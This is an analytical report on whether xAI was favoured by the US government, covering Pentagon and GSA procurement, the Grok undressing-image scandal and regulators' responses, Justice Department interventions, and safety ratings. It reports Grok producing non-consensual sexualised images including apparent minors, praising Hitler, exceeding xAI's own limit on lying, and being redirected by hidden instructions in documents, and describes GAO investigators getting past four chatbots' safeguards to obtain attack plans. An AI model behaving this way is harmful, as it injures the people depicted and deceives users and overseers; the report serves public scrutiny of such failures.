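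The Pentagon approved both chatbots at Impact Level 5, its standard for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information. The standard covers where data is stored and who can access it. Approval does not show that a model will refuse dangerous requests or detect deceptive instructions in a document. The second risk is real for Grok because hidden instructions had often redirected Grok 4.20 in xAI's own tests, and military staff will give Grok many documents from outside sources. The Pentagon may have tested for this privately or added its own filters, but it has not said so.

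### xAI and the other suppliers

To test for favour, it helps to set each decision beside what other developers got.

| Decision | xAI | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon awards, July 2025 | Up to $200 million | The same for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
| GSA approvals, August 2025 | Left out, then restored after a White House instruction | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic approved early in the month |
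| GSA discounts, 2025 | 42 cents per agency, from September | $1 for OpenAI and Anthropic, from August |
| Classified networks | Agreement in February 2026 | Claude already in use; Google and OpenAI reportedly later |
| GenAI.mil | August 2026 | Gemini in December 2025; ChatGPT on the same day as Grok; Claude kept out |

xAI never received a larger known sum than its competitors, and it was usually level with them or behind. On this measure there is little sign of favour. Yet equal treatment can itself be a favour to a company that would otherwise have been excluded, and of the four original suppliers only xAI is known to have drawn safety warnings from the NSA, GSA and the Pentagon's responsible-AI staff. Meta received no Pentagon award in July 2025, although its models were free to download, so the government had less need of a contract with it.

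The timing only partly supports the insulation explanation. The Pentagon made its award when Musk's relations with Trump were at their lowest, and GSA restored Grok before the two men had publicly reconciled. The classified agreement coincided with both Musk's return to favour and Anthropic's refusal. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left" company when he banned it, so the administration's hostility to a competitor may have helped xAI more than its affection for Musk did.

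The purchases also gave every developer a reason to loosen its terms of use. Anthropic lost its federal business for insisting on limits, while xAI kept its contracts despite repeated warnings about its model. OpenAI and Google had the same incentive as xAI, regardless of their ties to the White House. But these terms govern what the customer may do with a model, and a company can accept any lawful use and still test carefully.

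There is little evidence either way on whether federal money changed xAI's own testing. The Pentagon and GSA are not known to have required a model card, a limit on deception or an outside audit from the company. In April 2026, some weeks after Wiles's call, xAI published a card for Grok 4.20 with tests for sabotage and scheming that earlier cards lacked. The call or the GSA report may have prompted the tests, but xAI could equally have planned them months before.

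## How regulators and courts have treated xAI

In the last days of December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and Grok posted the resulting images publicly. Regulators in Asia, Europe and North America faced the same conduct by xAI within a few weeks, so their responses can be compared. If political proximity protected xAI, American federal agencies should have done less than other regulators or tried to stop them from acting. Inaction is hard to interpret because it has many causes, but obstruction usually leaves a record, such as a court filing or a letter.

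### How many images

A user would reply to someone's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and the Grok account would post an altered version in the same thread. People had done this since at least May 2025. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that the practice surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and that X did not restrict the feature until 8 January.

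The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X sued in 2023, estimated about 3 million in just under two weeks, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to Ta Nea's *Στο στόχαστρο της Κομισιόν η πλατφόρμα Χ του Ιλον Μασκ* (2026). Its figure is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers more days. The CCDH judged about 65 per cent of Grok's images to be sexualised, which implies about 4.6 million images in total. Neither estimate counts only illegal images, since a bikini picture of an adult is lawful in many countries.

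The number of children is the least certain figure, because researchers had to judge age from appearance. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, examined 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. About 2 per cent showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but only 30 images (0.15 per cent) showed young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. The equivalent rate in the CCDH estimate was about 0.5 per cent. Even at the lower rate, 4.6 million images would include almost 7,000 such pictures.

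A third analysis covered 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and found 6,700 sexualised images an hour, 84 times the combined output of the five largest deepfake sites. That rate would yield about 1.4 million images over nine days, so the estimates at least agree on the order of magnitude.

Grok's own website and app, which are separate from X, produced worse material. AI Forensics recovered about 800 items made there and judged that almost a tenth were realistic depictions of very young people in sexual activity. That share may not hold for the items the researchers could not recover.

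### Restrictions that depended on local law

On 9 January X stopped the Grok account from making images for users who did not pay, but everyone could still use the "Edit image" button on X and the separate Grok app. On 14 January Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok, and X announced that Grok would no longer put real people into revealing clothing. Storyboard18's *EU opens probe into Elon Musk's X over Grok sexual deepfake images* reports that this restriction applied only where such content is illegal.

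That limit matches what Musk said the same month about Grok obeying each country's laws. It also meant that xAI would treat the same request differently in different countries, so the restriction responded more to legal risk than to the harm.

The change worked poorly. CBS News reported on 26 January that users could still undress people without their consent. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters also found that Grok would make sexualised images of people even after reporters told it that those people had not agreed. By 19 March xAI had limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit pictures of celebrities were still on the platform in June.

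xAI also went after a customer. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to make child abuse images, its first suit of this kind, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports. People who have sued xAI argue the reverse, that the company is responsible for what its product makes.

### Three quick bans in Asia

Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on 10 January. Malaysia followed the next day, and the Philippines on 16 January. The Philippines restored access after five days, when xAI promised to remove certain tools. Malaysia restored it on 23 January, after X had added safety measures, and Indonesia did so on 1 February.

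European regulators had already obtained a concession without a block. Ta Nea reports that X announced its 14 January limits under pressure from them. A block deprives a company of users from the first hour, and the government does not have to prove a breach before imposing one. Japanese officials took a gentler approach, summoning X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January and giving it written questions, but a week later they had received no answer. Japan's AI law contains no penalties.

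The US government is not known to have punished any of the three countries for its block. Any protection xAI gained abroad from political proximity did not prevent the blocks in Indonesia and the Philippines. But neither government fined the company, and the US may not have considered a short ban in a smaller market worth a diplomatic dispute.

### Britain and a gap in the law

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act a week later. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, said all options were open, including a ban on X. Musk called Starmer's government "fascist", and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress, called for American sanctions if Britain banned X. Britain did not ban X, but there is no evidence that Luna's threat was the reason, and she did not speak for the administration.

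The investigation is unfinished. Ofcom (2026) announced in October that it had gathered its evidence on how X assessed the risk of illegal content, handled complaints and decided what to take down, but had not yet decided whether X broke the law. If it thinks X did, it must send X a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision.

Ofcom could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app, because the Act does not fully cover chatbots. xAI still restricted the app after Ofcom raised the matter. It blocked images of real people in revealing clothes, then stopped British users from making or viewing pornography with Grok's image tool and from having sexually explicit conversations with companions such as Ani.

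These are the clearest cases of xAI doing more than a regulator could force it to do, and they weaken the idea that the company responds only to enforceable law. But the British government was already bringing new offences into force, so xAI may have been anticipating a law rather than yielding to persuasion. It also did not announce the same limits for everyone.

### The European Commission

The Commission opened its Grok investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. According to Social Media Today's *EU Launches New Investigation Into X Over Grok-Generated Images*, the Commission is also examining a more specific duty, which requires X to send it a risk assessment before adding Grok functions that would greatly change the platform's risks.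 Few binding rules come this close to requiring safety work before a chatbot is released.

X's record on assessing Grok's risks looks poor. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. In one of them, X rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle analysed the corporate and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess, though X might argue that it is a separate service. Her article is an opinion piece based on a study she had not yet published.

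The case was still open in early December 2026. Vergnolle worries that pressure from Washington, which has been considerable, could weaken the outcome. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks, poor advertising transparency and limits on researchers' access to data, and Vice President Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio joined Musk in attacking the decision.

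But ten months is not slow by the Commission's standards. It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements only in December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. The earlier case against X took two years. The Commission opened the Grok inquiry seven weeks after Vance and Rubio attacked the fine, so their criticism did not deter it from investigating a Musk company again. *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*, on the minor website infokava, counts only two DSA fines so far, one for X and a larger one for the Chinese retailer Temu.

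An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December, almost a year after the flood of images.

### France, and the posts of 2025

Paris prosecutors were already investigating whether X had manipulated its algorithms and improperly extracted users' data. They widened the inquiry to include Holocaust denial by Grok and then the sexual deepfakes, which ministers had reported to them on 2 January. On 3 February they searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. They summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April, but he did not attend, and they said his absence would not stop the investigation.

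The French case is the most serious official response to Grok's extremist posts because it is criminal. In July 2025 a Turkish court had ordered a block on some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and Poland had said it would report xAI to the Commission. Both governments were partly defending their own politicians, not only policing extremism.

By March 2026, Irish police were conducting 244 investigations into images made with Grok, about half of them involving child abuse material. Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry in February, and Britain's has one too. Canada's privacy commissioner went further than most, finding in June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

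### American states

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January, two days after Ofcom opened its own. The outcome is unclear. On 23 January, 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop Grok from making sexual deepfakes. Baltimore sued the company in March under consumer protection law, and three teenagers from Tennessee sued over abuse images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them.

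Minnesota passed a law prohibiting websites, apps and software from letting users make sexual images of real people with AI. A company can face a penalty of up to $500,000, and xAI could be liable for an image it did not know about. The state Senate passed the bill unanimously, and only one member of the House opposed it. xAI sued three days before the law took effect on 1 August, arguing that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

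On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law. CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* reports that he criticised xAI for waiting three months to sue and saw no threat of irreparable harm. An appeals court then temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2 October 2026).

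xAI had an argument worth hearing. It said that its own policies already banned non-consensual sexual images, and strict liability could punish a company for one user who got past good safeguards. A developer could avoid that risk with certainty only by removing image editing altogether. But Grok's safeguards in January were not good, and state legislators had little reason to trust the company to enforce its policies.

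### The Justice Department takes a side

Between April and October 2026, the US Justice Department intervened for Musk's companies, or refused to help their opponents, in five disputes.

| First step in 2026 | Dispute | What the department did | Who else could benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | French criminal inquiry into X | Refused to help the prosecutors | Other American platforms, if it treats them alike |
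| 24 April | xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law | Joined with its own complaint | Every developer the law covers |
| June | A civil rights group's suit over xAI's gas turbines | Sided with xAI, later asking the court to bar the suit | Other companies facing private pollution suits |
| 18 August | xAI's suit against Minnesota | Filed arguments on the law's breadth | Other makers of image tools |
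| 24 September | X's and Musk's challenge to the EU fine | Applied to support them | Other American platforms |

The US Justice Department had a principled reason to refuse to help the French inquiry. American law protects much speech that is criminal elsewhere, and the department objected to using French criminal law to regulate what people say on an American platform. In a letter reported by The Wall Street Journal, its lawyers accused France of trying to "entangle the United States in a politically charged criminal proceeding". But by April the inquiry covered sexual deepfakes, including images of children, and the First Amendment does not protect real child abuse material. An xAI official thanked the department for rejecting an attempt to make "our CEO and several employees" give interviews, according to CNA's *US Justice Department refuses to assist French probe into Musk’s X*.

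The Colorado case concerns a 2024 law on "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that play a substantial part in decisions such as hiring, lending or medical care. The law would require developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and to disclose how they do so. xAI sued on 9 April. The company claimed that the law would force it to redesign, retrain or constrain Grok to match the state's opinions, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

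The department joined the case two weeks later, arguing instead that the law authorises discrimination because it exempts efforts to increase diversity. The administration had its own interest in the case. Trump's order of December 2025 had already set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and xAI's lawsuit gave it an opportunity to do so. A victory would free OpenAI and Google from the law as well.

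Even so, the government chose to intervene in a lawsuit brought by Musk's company. Harmeet Dhillon, who runs the Justice Department's civil rights division, said it was the department's first constitutional challenge in an AI case, according to Fox News' *Trump DOJ jumps into Musk xAI court battle*. No other AI developer had therefore received this kind of help before April. This is less damning than it sounds, because there was no competitor's suit to join. CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* describes the case as a single company's challenge until the government intervened.

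In Minnesota the department was more careful. It argued that the state had gone further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry, but it took no position on whether the judge should suspend the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Officials who wanted to help Musk regardless of the risk would have asked the judge to suspend it. Supporting a company accused of making child abuse images carries political risks, and the department may have been unwilling to go further.

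The U.S. Department of Justice's intervention in Europe concerned a fine against X that had nothing to do with Grok. The department's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) presents the intervention as a defence of American companies in general. The department objected that the Commission had looked past the legal owner of X to Musk and his other, unrelated companies. X's case was the first challenge to a DSA penalty to reach the EU's General Court, so any American government that disliked the DSA would have had an interest in the result. A ruling that narrows who counts as the provider of a service could also affect the Grok investigation, where the connection between X and xAI matters. The Commission replied that it would defend the fine with "a lot of evidence" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

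All five steps date from the months when Musk was back in favour, which fits the insulation explanation. But xAI filed neither of its state suits before April 2026, and the Commission did not fine X until December 2025. The department therefore had little to intervene in during the 2025 quarrel, and nobody can tell whether it would have refused to help Musk then.

Grok made its millions of sexualised images in December and January, before the department had taken any of these steps, so the department's support could have loosened xAI's practice at that time only if Musk expected it. The support could have a larger effect in future. If courts strike down laws like Minnesota's, a company that sets its limits according to what is illegal in each place will have less reason to keep those limits.

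### Gas turbines in Memphis

The dispute over xAI's power supply began in 2024, before Musk had any influence in Washington. The company ran gas turbines without air pollution permits to power its first data centre in Memphis. Local officials treated the turbines as temporary and therefore exempt, but residents and environmental groups disagreed. xAI later did much the same in Mississippi. Reuters reported the number of turbines as 59 in July 2026.

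The turbine case is a useful check because it has no connection with language models. It shows how xAI behaved towards an existing federal law that inspectors already enforced. The company built first and dealt with permits later under both Biden and Trump, so on the company's side the case supports the continuity explanation. A desire to catch up with OpenAI is enough to explain the hurry.

The government's side has changed more. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that left no permit exemption for gas turbines that a company calls portable or temporary. The rule went against xAI's position while Musk was regaining his influence. It isn't known to have led to a federal penalty.

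The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, then sued xAI over the Mississippi site. The Clean Air Act allows private citizens to sue polluters, largely so that enforcement does not depend on officials alone. The NAACP and its allies said that the turbines stood near homes, schools and churches and endangered families' health.

The Justice Department has sided with xAI in the NAACP's lawsuit over data center pollution. Moon (2026), in *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution*, reported in June that the department wanted the court to dismiss the case, and Cook and Chan date a motion to intervene to July. On 23 October the department asked the judge to declare that the suit cannot proceed over the government's objection. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026), a little-known site's summary of the filing, describes the department's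 reasoning. The Act entitles the federal government to intervene in such suits, and the department argues that this includes a right to end them. It also argues that the Constitution assigns enforcement of federal law to the president. The court had not ruled when the summary appeared.

This is the strongest single piece of evidence for leniency towards xAI, because the government was trying to stop private citizens from enforcing a federal law against one company, and the EPA had confirmed the permit requirement at issue months earlier. In the Colorado and European cases, the government attacked rules that bind many companies and that it disliked on principle.

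xAI's protection may come from its military contracts rather than personal favour, since the department cited national security and the military's use of Grok. The Pentagon also depends on OpenAI and Google, and it might defend their power plants just as firmly. No comparable intervention for one of their data centres is publicly known, but a fair comparison would require a competitor that also ran dozens of turbines without permits and then faced a similar suit.

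### When Washington treated xAI like the others

Federal agencies have not exempted xAI from all scrutiny. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, ordered xAI and six other companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the commission was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. It is unclear whether investigators have demanded anything from xAI. An industry-wide inquiry is some evidence against special protection, but opening one takes little effort, and the FTC's choice of whom to charge would be stronger evidence.

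The day before that confirmation, xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The companies accepted internal controls and outside auditors. The administration asked as much of Musk's company as of the other five, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so xAI gave up very little by signing. Once auditors begin work, the accord could provide better evidence of whether the White House favors xAI, for example if it presses a competitor over a bad audit but overlooks one of xAI's.

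Federal testing agreements have the same weakness, because developers join them by choice. If xAI joined one, that would suggest it was cooperating, but it would not prove that the government was strict with the company.

### The federal case that nobody brought

No federal agency is known to have penalised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a model card, exceeding its own limit on lying or letting Grok praise Hitler. This is weak evidence of political protection, because a regulator with no political sympathy for Musk would probably have done nothing either. Congress had not passed a statute requiring frontier safety tests, model cards or a published framework, so agencies had no such law to enforce. The FTC could in principle have accused xAI of deceiving customers by breaking its published policy, but such a case would have been unusual against any developer.

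Some federal law did apply to the sexualised images. Producing or distributing child abuse material is a crime, whether or not AI is used. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, also made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes. It requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint, but that duty began only on 19 May 2026, so the FTC had no removal rule to enforce against X in January.

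Federal inaction is somewhat more telling in criminal law. Prosecutors usually charge the person who asked for an image, and to charge a company they would have to prove what its managers knew. Safety staff at X say they had repeatedly warned managers that the tools might produce illegal pictures of children, so prosecutors had at least a starting point. French prosecutors searched the company's offices within five weeks of the first complaint. A US federal investigation could have been under way for months without outsiders knowing, but the Justice Department's known actions in 2026 supported Musk's companies.

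## How xAI compares with other developers

In July 2026, a panel of seven experts gave xAI a failing grade for safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked the company seventh of nine developers, with 0.65 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. Anthropic ranked first with 2.66, a C+. In December 2025, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had ranked xAI fourth of eight, with 1.17 points and a D.

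xAI's failing grade alone is weak evidence about the effect of political proximity. China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral scored lower, and neither has an owner close to the American president. The drop in xAI's grade is more useful evidence, provided other developers' grades did not drop too.

### Levels and changes

A company's score at one moment reflects all its differences from the others, such as its age, its staff and its founder's opinions. A low score is therefore not enough to tell whether political protection or a long-standing habit caused it.

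Changes in the scores suit the question better. The method, which economists call a difference in differences, subtracts the average change at companies without xAI's connections from the change in xAI's score. Old habits don't affect the result, because they lowered xAI's score both times. Neither does anything that affected all developers equally, such as fiercer competition or a stricter panel. The method assumes that xAI's score would have changed as much as the others' if Musk had had no friends in government, which nobody can check. It also misses any loosening that Trump's policies caused at every company, but that matters less here because the insulation explanation is about what xAI gained over its competitors.

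Between December 2025 and July 2026, xAI's score fell by 0.52 points. Of the four other American-owned developers in both editions, Anthropic lost 0.01, OpenAI 0.03 and Google DeepMind 0.07, while Meta gained 0.22. These four gained 0.03 on average, so xAI's change was 0.55 points worse than theirs, or more than half a letter grade.

The difference is smaller when xAI is compared with the three Chinese developers. Z.ai lost 0.24 points, DeepSeek 0.55 and Alibaba Cloud 0.11, an average loss of 0.30. xAI lost 0.22 more than that average, but slightly less than DeepSeek. Either group could be the right comparison. The American companies deal with the same federal government as xAI, but the Chinese ones had almost the same scores as xAI in December, between 0.98 and 1.12.

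### A year of grades

The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) extends the comparison to a full year.

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
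| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 | |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 | |

Seven developers appear in all three editions, and xAI is the only one that finished the year lower than it started.

For each edition, the institute gathers company documents, benchmark results, press reports and answers to a questionnaire. Reviewers grade each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute averages their grades. In July 2026, every company outside the top three got an F for existential safety, which covers plans for AI that people might be unable to control.

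Letter grades make small differences look large. OpenAI slipped from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points, and the institute still calls it a C+ in its text. xAI missed a D- by about 0.05 points. Its drop of three places also looks worse than it was, because only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in December.

Most of xAI's loss came in two areas. Its governance grade fell from D to F and its information-sharing grade from C to D. If one converts the letters into points, these two account for about three quarters of the fall. Current harms was already an F in December, so the flood of sexualised images that winter explains little of it, and neither do two new measures in that area, on serious incidents and military use. (An F covers everything below 0.7, so some further loss may be hidden inside it.)

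xAI also left the questionnaire unanswered in 2026, for the first time since the index began. Sixteen of its questions concern whistleblowing, which forms a large part of the governance grade. Meta did the reverse. It had ignored the questionnaire in December and answered it in 2026, and its grades for governance and information sharing both rose. Part of the gap that opened between the two companies may therefore come from who filled in a form.

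That can't be the whole explanation, because Z.ai answered both times and its governance grade also fell from D to F. DeepSeek answered neither time, and its grade fell just as far. The panel seems to have marked governance more severely at the weaker companies. Two of December's eight reviewers had left and one new reviewer had joined, which is enough to shift an average. Still, answering a questionnaire takes almost no effort, and xAI became less open when it decided to stop. By then the company had lost most of the people who might have answered it.

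One reviewer on the panel found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, including a lack of data on whether Grok could speed up AI research. The Future of Life Institute also found no procedure linking a breached limit to a release decision, a gap already evident in practice with Grok Code Fast 1. The institute's statement that xAI has no meaningful safety team matches what former staff have said, but it may be based on the same press reports, so it adds little evidence.

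The three editions, together with the first one in December 2024, roughly follow the phases of Musk's standing. Only one of the three changes in xAI's grade is what the insulation explanation predicts:

- Its grade rose from D- to D in July 2025, on evidence that the institute collected mostly while Musk was in office. It should have fallen.
- Its score barely moved by December, on evidence that ran to 8 November and covered the whole quarrel with Trump. It should have risen, and the six other developers gained 0.29 points on average.
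- It fell in July 2026, when Musk was back in favour, as predicted.

xAI's overall score held steady in late 2025, but two of its component grades changed more. Its grade for risk assessment rose from F to D after it published full model cards, while its grade for current harms, which then depended mostly on benchmarks, fell from D+ to F. The failing grade of 2026 is slightly out of date because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before xAI published its latest framework and the Grok 4.5 model card.

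Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A panel of sceptics would probably have given every company higher marks for existential safety. That is a good reason to distrust the level of the marks, but it affects changes in them much less, because most of the reviewers stayed the same.

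### What the frameworks promise

Ratings by SaferAI, a French nonprofit, are harder to compare over time. SaferAI gave xAI 0 out of 5 in October 2024. In its next round, in 2025, it gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. xAI had published a draft framework in between, but SaferAI had also changed its method. It had stopped counting model cards and research papers and now counted only frameworks, which could help a company that published little research.

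The fullest version of this work, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve companies on 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave equal weight to four parts of a framework: how a company identifies risks, how it sets limits on them, how it reduces them ("treatment"), and who makes the decisions ("governance").

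| Developer | Overall | Identification | Limits | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

xAI tied with the chipmaker NVIDIA and finished ahead of three smaller developers. Its framework matched Google DeepMind's on identifying risks and setting limits, and beat it on governance. Treatment pulled it down, with the lowest score of the twelve. With a median score for treatment, xAI would have reached 20 per cent, level with Google DeepMind.

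xAI scored 5 per cent because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" to protect its models, which Stelling and colleagues scored at zero. Amazon wrote almost three pages on the same subject and got 74 per cent. xAI did well where it wrote something concrete. Its risk model, which describes five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, was the best in any of the frameworks, and its protection for whistleblowers scored 75 per cent.

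These marks are for the August 2025 RMF, and the best and worst of them are now partly out of date. xAI got a zero for protection of model weights, but it described its protections in December 2025, which would presumably have raised the mark. Its best mark was for whistleblowing, and it removed the passages on that subject in June 2026.

xAI's framework was somewhat worse than a typical one, but the low scores across the table matter as much as xAI's place in it. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would still have scored only 51 per cent. No company said how likely a catastrophe would have to be before it refused to go on, and none promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

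SaferAI helped G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third with 24 per cent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this help. It doesn't directly affect xAI's score, but it is a reason not to read much into G42's ranking.

### Do the ratings reward paperwork?

Stelling and colleagues' ratings depend largely on what companies write about their safety practices. They concede that they may underrate a company that takes precautions without describing them and overrate one that breaks its written promises. They also check whether a framework contains a limit, but not whether the limit is sensible, so xAI could earn credit for its numerical limit on lying however lenient that limit was.

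The ratings also disagree because they count different documents. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at practice more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Mistral told Axios that the institute's method penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add the safeguards each use requires. That complaint is fair for business software but less convincing for a dangerous model, since a customer who can add safeguards can also remove them.

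The objection applies less to xAI than to a company that has never published anything. xAI could have improved its scores with little effort by describing its security or answering the questionnaire. The NSA, which did not need to rely on xAI's publications, also judged Grok worse than Claude.

Even so, the ratings support the claim that xAI became less open in 2026 more firmly than the claim that it became less careful.

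The ratings also miss several things that mattered in xAI's case. No rating tracks daily changes to system prompts, though such changes caused most of Grok's scandals in 2025. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Outsiders also can't see whether a safety team's warning has ever stopped a release.

### Late safety reports at Google and OpenAI

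xAI was not the first large developer to release a model in 2025 without its safety report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published a short model card about three weeks later, having described the first release as experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card at all, and told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. A year earlier OpenAI had taken three months to publish a card for GPT-4o. Judged by delay alone, xAI's six weeks for Grok 4 fall within the range of its competitors.

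In July 2025 Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also had problems with their releases, but that they at least did something to assess a model's safety beforehand and document their findings. He called xAI's failure to do so reckless. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety completely irresponsible. TechCrunch reported both comments.

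Both men worked for competitors, and Marks probably overstated his criticism of xAI's testing, since Hendrycks said that xAI had tested Grok 4 and its August model card contained results. His criticism of xAI's documentation was correct when he wrote it. Google and OpenAI had already published detailed safety results for earlier models, so a late card was unusual for them, whereas xAI had never published such results for any model. Grok 4 was also xAI's most capable model, while OpenAI was selling stronger models than GPT-4.1 and had published safety results for them.

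The excuses also deserve some suspicion. Calling a model experimental doesn't make it less dangerous once the public can use it, and if a developer can decide which of its models are "frontier", it can avoid any report it doesn't want to write.

The lapses at Google and OpenAI count against the insulation explanation. Both happened in the spring of 2025, when neither company had an owner in the government, and no regulator is known to have penalised either. xAI therefore received ordinary treatment when it went unpunished over Grok 4, and competition is enough to explain why all three companies released models before their paperwork was ready.

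### Tests that included Grok

Tests by outsiders avoid the problem of paperwork because the testers question the models directly. The most prominent was by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress. In the spring of 2026, its staff secretly tested whether four chatbots, Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, would help plan an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the GAO tested two of them, chosen at random, on a bombing and the other two on an attack on the electricity grid.

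All four chatbots refused some requests, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got past these safeguards every time and got a plan from each one in less than 12 hours. They combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, outside experts judged that the plans would have worked at least in part.

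The GAO published its report in November 2026 without identifying which chatbot gave which answers, so readers can't tell whether Grok was the easiest or the hardest to misuse. Naming the chatbots would not have helped much, because each was tested on only one scenario. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare the four chatbots.

The test is still relevant to xAI because Anthropic's model failed as well. Determined GAO investigators got past the safeguards of a company graded C+ and a company graded F in half a day. The difference between the grades may be real, but it did not change the result for skilled people with time to spare. It could matter more with less skilled users, whom the GAO did not test.

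xAI replied that it had not "been idle" since the tests and had improved every layer of its technology, including Grok's training, its filters and its ability to recognise hidden criminal intent. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes the letter. The other three companies made similar assurances. None of them has been able to show the public that the same investigators would now fail.

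GSA may have a larger comparison. In August 2025 its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described how the agency tests models from xAI, Anthropic and others. Staff question each model with no system prompt, then with an ordinary one, then with one designed to bring out bad behaviour. This design suits Grok, whose behaviour had changed so much with its instructions. FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate* reports that a safety board would then decide whether to approve each family of models. GSA has not published the scores, which would be better evidence than any rating because every model faced the same questions and the testers did not depend on developers' disclosures.

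The few comparative results that have come out are mixed. The NSA and a GSA team were critical of Grok, while LatchBio was favourable, according to xAI. Grok may well have improved in biology, where xAI has done its most serious safety work, but not elsewhere.

### Developers without friends in Washington

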